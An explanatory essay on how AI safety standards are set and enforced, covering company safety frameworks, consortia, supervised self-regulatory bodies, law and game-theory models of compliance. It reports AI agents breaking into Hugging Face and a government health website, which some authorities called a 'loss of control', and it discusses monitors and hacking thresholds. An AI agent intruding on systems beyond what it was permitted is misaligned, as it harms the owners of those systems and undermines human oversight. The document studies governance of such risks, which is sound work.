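# Industry consortia and single companies as setters of shared AI safety standards

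## What are shared AI safety standards, and who can set them?

A shared AI safety standard is a written rule or test for the safety of AI systems that governments, customers or rival companies expect more than one company to follow. Such standards matter most for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the rules these companies follow are *single-vendor standards*, which one company wrote and can change alone, even if others imitate them. Others come from a *consortium*, a body in which several companies jointly write or maintain standards under agreed rules. Governments have also begun to legislate.

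A developer usually sets out its own rules in a *safety framework*, a document that specifies which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it contains most of the kinds of standard discussed here.

### What the standards contain

Whoever writes a safety standard must first decide which dangers it covers. OpenAI tracks three hazard categories: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the use of AI to speed up AI research itself. It adds a capability to the list only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, saying the risk did not fit these criteria, and left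 it to other company policies. Two developers with different lists can both truthfully report that they tested for every danger they track.

Within a category, a *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous ability at which extra safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. Models at High need safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development.

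A threshold means little without a *test protocol*, which specifies how to measure it. Two developers could adopt the same threshold, test the same model in different ways and reach opposite verdicts. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do when others use it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks. The company worried about contamination (a model may have seen the answers in training), so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

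*Vetted access* means giving a restricted capability only to users who have passed a check of identity or purpose. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to follow with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company conceded the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

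Rules on *incident reports* specify what a company must disclose after a failure, to whom and how fast. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (programs that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into an Australian government health website. The Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure of the health-site incident inadequate. On 10 November it announced a plan to make rapid notification compulsory, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

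*Permission protocols* govern what an agent may do without asking. When the monitor on Astra pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. For customers who use the model through their own software, the task stops. This rule covers only one company's products. A shared rule would matter more for permissions than in other areas, because one company's agent may spend much of its time operating tools that other companies built.

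### Writing, checking and punishing

One body may write a standard, another may check whether companies keep to it, and a third may punish those that do not. OpenAI has begun to separate the first two jobs. It writes its own framework, and its internal Safety Advisory Group checks each model against it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would check as well: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

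In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's account of the terms of that outside checking. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The commentator welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

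These assessors can only publish their findings, so any penalty has to come from someone else. California sued OpenAI the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that writing specifications and running evaluations should be separate jobs with separate funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment but not for the writing of specifications, and institutions that serve the public would run the evaluations. They cite as a warning the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would keep writing and checking in one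 organization, with separate staffs, a board on which independent members outnumber industry members, and oversight by a government agency. He wants the drafting to benefit from the industry's speed and inside knowledge.

The disagreement is over whether a well-composed board can offset its funders' influence. Independence alone will not settle the matter, because evaluators also need access to what they are evaluating. Nguyen and colleagues, like others, want independence, but they add that companies now grant testers access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, and one release at a time. An independent evaluator on those terms may see less than an in-house one.

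### The range of arrangements

The table lists six ways of holding a standard, from most private to most public. The entries for foundations and consortia describe the usual pattern, but details depend on each body's charter.

| Arrangement | Who can change the text | Who pays | Whom it can expel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | The company's leadership | The company | Nobody, though the company can cut off a customer |
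| A company's published specification | The company, while others may keep using an old version | The company | Nobody |
| Foundation | Maintainers, under the foundation's charter | Members and donors, often partly in staff time | A member from its seat, but not a user from the text |
| Consortium | The members, by vote or consensus | The members | A member, which may go on selling its product |
| Supervised self-regulatory organization | The body's board, with the supervising agency's approval | The industry, through fees or a levy | A member, which then loses its place in the regulated market |
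| Law | The legislature, or a regulator to which it has given the power | Taxpayers or a levy, with companies bearing the cost of compliance | Nobody, since there is no membership, but the state can fine or ban |

A company policy and a published specification are more alike than their names suggest. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values and admitted that current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. Outsiders can read such a document, copy it and quote it back to the company, but they have no vote on its contents.

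A *foundation* is a non-profit that holds a specification's name and legal rights so that no single company owns them. The original author can no longer withdraw the text or rewrite it alone, though its engineers may still do most of the drafting. In a consortium, the companies share the writing from the start or take it over together. OpenAI, for instance, sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that writes a specification for recording where images and other media came from. It also names the Frontier Model Forum among the industry bodies whose feedback it may use in assessing risk. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also be a consortium, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mean to start it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

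A *self-regulatory organization*, or SRO, is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A supervised SRO does so under a government agency. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has used the same form for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas says the key features of a supervised SRO are compulsory membership, industry funding and an agency with the power to direct or veto. The agency's powers vary. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the SROs it supervises, whereas the federal energy regulator can order the grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular issue but, according to Thomas, cannot penalise it for a poor proposal. For AI, he proposes a levy on the providers of computing power, which would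 keep any one developer's contribution from having too much influence. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would have no vote.

Law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement, but it sometimes still leaves the drafting to them. For example, OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as the framework the company keeps under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Government signatures alone do not make an agreement law. In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call" that promises common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how the signatories would enforce it, and that the United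 States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

### Four tests, and what counts as durable

*Capture* occurs when a standard is controlled by those it should constrain, or used by them against their rivals. A developer might write a rule so weak that it never constrains anyone, or one so expensive that only large companies can afford to obey it. Thomas gives the government supervisor the power to decide which developers an SRO covers, because established members would have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves.

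*Fragmentation* is the coexistence of several standards for the same matter that nobody can compare or combine. Differences in wording are easier to resolve than differences in measurement. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Several companies could therefore agree to the same number but mean different things by it.

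*Lock-in* occurs when leaving a standard or supplier is so difficult or expensive that users stay even though they would prefer another. For example, a security firm might pass one developer's identity check and build its work around that developer's restricted model. If no other developer recognises the check, the firm must start again to switch. A single common standard would help this firm, but it could also lock in a whole industry, and it would make capture more rewarding.

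*Enforcement* is the ability to discover a breach and leave the offender worse off than if it had complied. It may rely on publicity, loss of membership, a court, or a *backstop*, which is an outside power, usually a government, that acts if the industry body does not.

A standard is durable if members still follow it when doing so means losing revenue or time. Years of compliance are weak evidence of durability if complying required no sacrifice. Members must also follow the rule as it stood, so a rule loosened to fit a product doesn't count as durable. Durability is narrower than merit, since a bad rule can be durable and good evidence can justify changing a rule even when following it has become inconvenient. It is hard to tell whether a rule was changed because of the evidence or for money, especially when the company that would profit also weighs the evidence.

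OpenAI's conduct provides an example on each side. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI said pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 hurt it competitively. But OpenAI itself made the decision and reported the effect, so the episode is evidence about its management that autumn more than about whether any rule was binding. On the other side, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model above "medium risk", and that it dropped this promise in its April 2025 revision. Safety specialists disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

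### Who may raise the threshold for hacking?

Suppose a developer must restrict the release of any model whose hacking ability reaches a set threshold. One of its models is slightly above that level, and the developer expects to lose customers if it restricts release. If the threshold were raised a little, the developer could sell the model to the general public. Who is allowed to raise the threshold?

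Under OpenAI's company policy, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, may change its safety framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI kept the 2025 conditions for the Critical level almost word for word when it placed Astra at that level in September 2026, after delaying parts of the model's development and release. But it was already redrafting the framework by then, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August, so it was revising its own rules while it had a model they affected.

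A company can also change its safeguards without changing the threshold. OpenAI treats vetted access as one of several ways to guard against misuse, along with training the model to refuse and monitoring its users. It could decide that refusals and monitoring are enough and open the capability to everyone. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own, provided it judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announces the change and remains more protective than the rival.

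If the threshold were in a published specification that other developers had adopted, OpenAI could still raise its own figure, and the others could keep the old one, leaving two thresholds in the market. If a foundation maintained the specification, its maintainers could refuse the change, but OpenAI could still apply a laxer threshold as long as it did not use the foundation's name for it. In a consortium, the outcome would depend on a vote, and so on which models the members were developing. Members with a model near the threshold would gain from raising it, while members further behind might prefer to leave it unchanged, and a developer that lost the vote could resign.

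A developer could not resign from a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) of the kind Thomas describes. Technical staff would draft the new threshold, and both the board and the government agency would have to approve it before it took effect. The agency could also demand a stricter threshold and impose its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. If a law fixed the figure, only the legislature or its regulator could change it. Australia's announcement does not yet contain a figure. Where a law requires a developer to keep a framework but lets it choose the thresholds, the chief executive still decides them.

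In early December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers share such thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also want limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could adjust as confidence in safety techniques grows. InfoCom points out that they left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

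## Why is a safety standard harder to hold together than a compatibility standard?

Altman and Brockman's proposal names no enforcer, but many successful standards have none either. The International Telecommunication Union has kept the world's telecommunications networks working together since 1865, and most bodies like it cannot punish a company that ignores them. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) explains that these bodies rely on persuasion and on *network effects*, which occur when a product becomes more useful as more people use products that work with it. They are best known for *compatibility standards*, design rules that let products work together, such as screw threads, internet protocols and, more recently, the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools.

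### Why firms that match stay matched

In an invented example, two firms each have a protocol, and their products work together only if both firms use the same one. The table gives firm 1's earnings first and firm 2's second.

| | Firm 2 uses firm 1's protocol | Firm 2 uses its own protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its own protocol | 8, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Firm 1 uses firm 2's protocol | 3, 3 | 6, 8 |

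Suppose both firms have adopted firm 1's protocol. Firm 2 earns 6, less than the 8 it would earn if both used its own protocol. But if it switches back alone, it earns only 3. Firm 1 would also lose by switching. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Agreement on firm 2's protocol is an equilibrium for the same reason. Nobody needs to inspect or fine firm 2, because leaving the standard would immediately cut its earnings by 3.

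Farrell and Simcoe describe the general form of this game. Each firm earns B if their designs don't match and C if they do, plus a bonus D if they match on the design it prefers. In the example, B is 3, C is 6 and D is 2. The bonus may come from patent fees, a head start over rivals or not having to redesign existing products. When D is close to zero, almost any way of choosing a design will do. As D grows, each firm pushes harder for its own design.

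Agreement is therefore stable once the firms reach it, but they may struggle to get there. Suppose they choose without talking, and each picks its own protocol with a probability of five in eight, which leaves the other firm indifferent between the two protocols. They will fail to match 53% of the time, and each will earn about 4.9 on average, less than the 6 it would earn if both used the other firm's protocol.

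### Committees agree more often, but slowly

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways of solving this problem. In a committee, firms negotiate before either makes an irreversible choice. In a market, one firm commits to a design and hopes the other will follow. In their model, the committee takes longer but reaches agreement more often, and it does better even when the value of speed is taken into account. A mixture, in which the firms negotiate but either may commit without waiting for the other, does better than the committee alone. Farrell and Simcoe explain that the freedom to act alone speeds up the process, while the negotiations make the industry less likely to split.

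Committees are slow because holding out can be profitable. Suppose the earnings in the example recur every year, and firm 2 could win by refusing to agree for one year. It would lose 3 in that year and gain 2 in every later year, so it would be ahead from the middle of the third year. Firm 1 can do the same calculation. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) model such a contest as a war of attrition, in which the side that can wait longer wins. The delay has some use because it can select the better proposal. They also find that a neutral party with no special knowledge can improve matters by breaking deadlocks. A government agency might therefore help a standards committee even if it knew much less than the companies.

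The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the internet, provides good evidence on delay. Its working groups publish a standard only after reaching "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants. The private sector's share of all participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) linked a slowdown in the IETF's output between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would profit as the internet became commercial.

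The data in the 2010 manuscript of that article cover 2,601 draft documents from 249 working groups. Simcoe measured the commercial stakes by the share of company addresses on each group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups may also have had harder technical problems than academic ones, so comparing the two was not enough. He also needed documents that went through the same review but that participants had little reason to fight over. The IETF publishes such documents as "informational" or "experimental" papers, which do not carry its endorsement.

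Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation lengthened the process for standards by 7.8 days compared with these other papers. Participation rose by about 30 points, which implies a delay of roughly eight months. The average standard in the sample took 774 days. Simcoe's other main estimates range from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, and the estimate was 5.4 days when he compared only documents from the same working group. The effect was strongest near the top of the internet's layered design, where companies were building new products.

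Proposals with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to bargain with, since a university can't easily offer a patent licence or trade concessions between committees. Independent researchers on an AI safety committee could be in the same position.

The delay may not be a net loss. In an earlier draft of the study, standards that took longer were also cited more, though important standards may attract both more argument and more citations. Companies fought over the IETF's standards because its endorsement was valuable, and the conflict did not drive them away. Simcoe could study delay separately from compliance because compatibility standards are self-enforcing. He warns that with codes of conduct, the trouble may come after the agreement, when members have to keep to it.

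### What changes when the rule is about safety

A safety standard is harder to hold together than a compatibility standard because a firm may gain by breaking it even while everyone else follows it. Companies can still write safety standards. About 43% of American National Standards concern compatibility, according to Farrell and Simcoe, and much of the rest concern safety and performance measurement.

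In a second invented example, two AI developers each start with earnings of 10. Adopting safeguards costs a developer 3. A developer that skips them takes 4 from a rival that adopts them, because it can release sooner or offer a less restricted product. Each developer that skips safeguards also lowers both developers' earnings by 2, for instance through accidents that make customers wary of the whole industry.

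| | Firm 2 adopts safeguards | Firm 2 skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 adopts safeguards | 7, 7 | 1, 12 |
| Firm 1 skips them | 12, 1 | 6, 6 |

If both companies adopt the standard, each earns 10 minus 3 for safeguards, or 7. If both skip it, neither pays for safeguards, but each suffers 2 in damage twice and earns 6. If only one adopts, it pays 3 for safeguards, loses 4 to its rival and suffers 2 in damage, which leaves it with 1. Its rival earns 10 plus 4 minus 2, or 12.

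If firm 2 adopts the standard, firm 1 earns 12 by skipping it and 7 by adopting it. If firm 2 skips, firm 1 earns 6 by skipping and 1 by adopting. Skipping dominates adopting because it earns firm 1 5 more in either case. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so the two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both skip and earn 6, although each would earn 7 if both adopted.

Talking does not solve this problem. Even if the two developers agreed that safeguards were in their common interest and signed a standard, each would still earn 5 more by breaking it. In the protocol example, by contrast, a signed agreement gives each firm good reason to keep its promise.

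A single company can also lead more easily on compatibility than on safety. A firm that commits first to its own protocol earns 8, because its rival's best reply is to follow and earn 6. A developer that commits first to safeguards earns 1, because its rival's best reply is still to skip them. The developer could protect itself by promising safeguards only for as long as its rival has them, and OpenAI's framework contains a cautious version of this condition. But then a single defection can end the safeguards at both companies.

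Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that AI developers are in this position. If a company spends more on safety, it releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. He quotes Anthropic's explanation for abandoning a safety guarantee, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation fits his argument but is weak evidence for it, since a company that merely found its own rule too expensive could say the same thing.

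Some AI safety rules have different payoffs. Developers might all benefit from a common format for incident reports, as they would from a common protocol, while each still preferred not to report its own incidents. Protecting a model from theft is largely in its owner's interest, so a standard for it may need little enforcement. Conversely, some parts of a compatibility standard are not self-enforcing. A computer that ignores the internet's rules for slowing down on a busy network may get its own data through faster at everyone else's expense. Any rule is harder to sustain if a company would be better off breaking it while the others complied.

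### How large a sanction would have to be

In the safeguards example, a firm that skips safeguards saves 3 on them and gains 4 in its competition with the other firm, but bears 2 of the damage it causes. Its net gain is 5, so a sanction must exceed 5 to make adopting safeguards the better choice.

This assumes that someone catches every breach. If only half of breaches are caught, the expected sanction is half the full one, so the full sanction has to exceed 10. If only a quarter are caught, it has to exceed 20. In general, the sanction must exceed the gain from the breach divided by the chance of detection.

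A developer that skips safeguards while its rival adopts them earns 12, so if it has no other assets, it cannot pay a fine of more than 12. If the chance of detection is below 5 in 12, or about 42%, even that fine is too small to deter it. Better detection would help, and so would a penalty that takes away the firm's future business. Thomas proposes that a supervised industry body should be able to suspend a model, fine its developer or, in extreme cases, bar the developer from operating. He also expects compulsory membership to end the race between developers, but each member would still gain from a breach that nobody noticed.

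Most of the gain from skipping safeguards in this example comes from competition. If skipping them won no customers, it would be worth only 1, and a sanction slightly above 1 would be enough to deter it. So a penalty that works in a market with little competition may be too small when rivals are closely matched and a few weeks' lead wins large contracts.

### Who checks, and who chooses the checker?

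Detection depends on who does the checking, and companies often choose their own checkers. Lerner and Tirole (2006) study this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. A sponsor, such as a company promoting a technology, wants a certifier to persuade users that its product is good. Some certifiers care mostly about users, while others care more about the sponsor. In their model, a tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but users have more confidence in its approval.

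Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and users benefit only if it is at least 7. Without a certificate, users expect a quality of 5 and refuse to buy. A strict certifier approves only products of 7 or more, so the sponsor has a 30% chance of approval. A lenient certifier approves products of 4 or more. Their average quality is 7, just high enough for users to buy, and the sponsor's chance of approval doubles to 60%. The sponsor therefore chooses the lenient certifier, and half of the approved products leave their users worse off.

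A sponsor picks the friendliest certifier that users will still trust. The sponsor of a product that already looks attractive can use a friendlier certifier, while the sponsor of a doubtful one needs a tougher certifier and may also have to offer users concessions, such as free patent licences. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *Certifying New Technologies*, add that a certifier close to users earns their trust but may put sponsors off.

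The evidence broadly supports this model. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, collected data on nearly 60 standards bodies and found that bodies more oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions from sponsors. The relationship was weaker in fields with few competing bodies, where sponsors had less choice. Two of the three researchers had built the model they were testing. Their data concern patent policies, so the study provides little direct evidence about safety.

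Sponsors may have even more freedom with safety certificates. In the model, users keep the certifier honest because they suffer if the product is bad. But if someone uses an AI system to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers, even though it may never have been the developer's customer. Customers who do not bear the harm have less reason to check whether a certificate is any good. A developer could then choose a very lenient certifier without losing sales, unless a regulator, an insurer or a large buyer insisted on a better one. A lenient certifier is also less likely to detect breaches, so the sanction for those that do come to light would need to be larger.

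### What the safeguards example leaves out

The two developers in the example compete only once, but real developers compete again with every new model, so each could threaten to drop its safeguards for good if the other broke the agreement. A developer that broke it would then gain 5 once and lose 1 in every later round, because both firms would earn 6 instead of 7. A developer would keep its word if it valued each round at least five-sixths as much as the one before and expected its rival to notice a breach immediately. A developer that believed the next model would decide the whole market would care much less about later rounds. The threat is also unattractive, because carrying it out would leave both developers without safeguards.

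Reputation could help if customers preferred careful developers. A good reputation would have to be worth more than 5 to outweigh the gain from skipping. Customers would also need a way to tell who was careful, which brings back the problem of the friendly certifier.

Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. If a developer that skipped safeguards had to compensate its rival for the 2 it inflicts through accidents, its gain would fall from 5 to 3. If it also owed outsiders more than 3, it would do better to adopt the standard. Thomas doubts this would work for catastrophes, since a developer that expects to be bankrupt afterwards has little reason to fear damages. The example leaves out harm to the public, so even if both developers adopt the standard, the safeguards may be weaker than the public would choose.

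Finally, neither developer in the example has power over the other. In many industries one company is strong enough to set the rules itself, as AT&T once did for anyone who wanted to connect to the American telephone network. Apple decides which applications may run on its phones, and browser makers can stop trusting a company that issues security certificates for websites. If access to such a company's product is worth more than the gain from a breach, the threat of losing access is a sufficient sanction, and no committee has to vote on it. The company is unlikely to use that sanction against itself, however. Farrell and Simcoe note that a dominant company can act quickly and break deadlocks, but may be neither benevolent nor good at recognising the best technology.

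## How do single developers set safety rules, and how far do those rules diverge?

No AI developer can force its safety rules on its rivals, because none controls anything they need as much as telephone makers once needed AT&T's network. The rules have spread by imitation instead, since a developer can read a rival's safety framework and adapt the parts it likes without permission. The largest developers' frameworks now have much the same structure, but their contents differ so much that the same test result could require one company to halt development and allow another to continue.

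### How one company's policy became a model

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It paired levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The company could keep building as usual until then, but it had committed to a costly pause if its protections fell short.

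OpenAI soon followed with its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It covered autonomy, biological security, hacking and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a catalogue of AI policies. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks.

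Developers acknowledge some of the borrowing. In footnotes to its 2025 revision, OpenAI credits Meta with influencing its criteria for which dangers to track, and notes that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic had introduced its versions six months earlier. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as background.

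When one company copies another's safety rules, later changes to the original don't automatically carry over. Anthropic now relies mainly on Risk Reports, which cover all its released models together, while OpenAI's published text still calls for a Capabilities Report on each model. Under a shared specification, someone would have had to decide whether both companies should switch.

Legislators have also borrowed from developers' frameworks. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a developer that writes its framework early can influence what the law later requires of its rivals.

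### What the current texts require

The table compares three published frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of its policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that can appoint some of the company's directors. A *misaligned* system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google (version 3.1, April 2026) |
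|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Threshold for hacking | None | Two levels, High and Critical, which describe what the model can do | One level, which describes how much expected harm the model adds |
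| When tests run | For a Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis if a new release is significantly more capable | Before each covered release, and during development if the model may already pose a severe risk | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if new abilities could undermine the earlier verdict |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on risks from rivals' models | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | An "appropriate governance function" |
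| Outside review | Compulsory for some reports on the most capable models, and whenever the trust requests it; a yearly check of procedure | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | At Google's discretion |
| Who may change the text | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the trust | The chief executive or a designate, though the board can reverse the decision | Google's corporate governance bodies review changes, at least once a year |

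Developers can reach different decisions about the same model just because their lists of dangers differ. Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. A model that reached it would need a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Neither OpenAI, which removed persuasion from its list in 2025, nor Anthropic has a threshold for persuasion.

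Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed rules on outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be approved by the trust, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But a review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusion. OpenAI's use of four embedded assessors goes beyond what its framework requires, so the company could end that scheme without breaking the framework.

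Google's text does not name the members of the body that approves a release. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) identified the reviewer at the time as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Ayobami objects that developers essentially report to their own internal bodies, so the public can't tell whether they follow their rules.

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also have frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which subjects each of 12 companies' policies covers. All 12 cover who is accountable and how the policy may change. Nine cover how often the company will test its models, eight cover conditions for halting development, and seven cover *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. Meta's policy covers all five subjects, but xAI's covers only the first two.

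METR's method is good at finding gaps, but it can't show how strict a rule is. For example, Anthropic's policy contained conditions for halting development both before and after February 2026, even though the company greatly weakened them that month.

Meta's wording also makes its levels hard to compare with OpenAI's. In the 2025 version that Ayobami quotes, a model is Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical before considering whether its safeguards are good enough. If the two companies had equally dangerous models with equally good safeguards, OpenAI's could therefore be Critical when Meta's was not.

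### One test result, several duties

Suppose these developers give equally capable models the same test, and each model breaks into eight of ten simulated company networks without human help. The networks are reasonably well defended, but none of the models can find unknown flaws in the most secure systems.

At OpenAI, this result would put the model at High. The company would have to protect it from theft during development, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against misaligned behaviour before using it widely in-house. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that hacking is the only category in which OpenAI's thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment.

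Google's threshold is enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". A score of eight out of ten would not settle whether a model had crossed it, because the added harm depends on how many attackers would use the model, what they would attack and how quickly defenders would respond, none of which the score measures. If Google decided that its model had crossed the threshold, it would need a safety case before releasing the model, but not before using it internally or developing it further.

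At Anthropic, the model would cross no threshold, because the Responsible Scaling Policy has none for hacking. Anthropic could still restrict it under other policies or discuss hacking in a Risk Report. According to Ayobami, the 2025 version of Meta's rules required a model to have every ability that a catastrophic scenario needs, so a model that could enter a network but not do serious damage there might stay below Meta's threshold.

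If each developer's next model could also find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, OpenAI's model would be Critical. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Google's framework has only one threshold for hacking, and Anthropic's has none.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model. It confirmed them on 1 September and released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* notes that the Critical threshold had been theoretical until Astra.

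The release came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI writes the standard for ending a halt, so a halt lasts only until OpenAI is satisfied. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, warned that the new safeguards might sometimes stop legitimate work. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, 11 days after the warning about Astra.

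All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but these thresholds diverge just as much. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, provided that AI plausibly caused much of the increase and the pace seems likely to rise further. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective effort by 9 each year, so doubling the rate of progress would multiply it by 81 (9 times 9) in one year.

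OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google's lower threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but Google doesn't specify a rate. A developer working three times as fast as in 2024 could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's, while Google would have to judge whether that speedup was substantial.

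The frameworks are more alike on protecting models from theft, because Google and Anthropic both refer to a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute. Both recommend roughly level 4 for AI that can fully automate AI research. However, Google stresses that the whole field must adopt it, while Anthropic lists it as a recommendation for the industry and itself promises only ambitious security research. Every developer has reason to protect its own models, but evidently not enough to promise such expensive protection alone. Google also adopts RAND's goals but not its list of concrete measures, so two companies at "level 4" might have quite different defences.

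### What happens when a rival is less careful?

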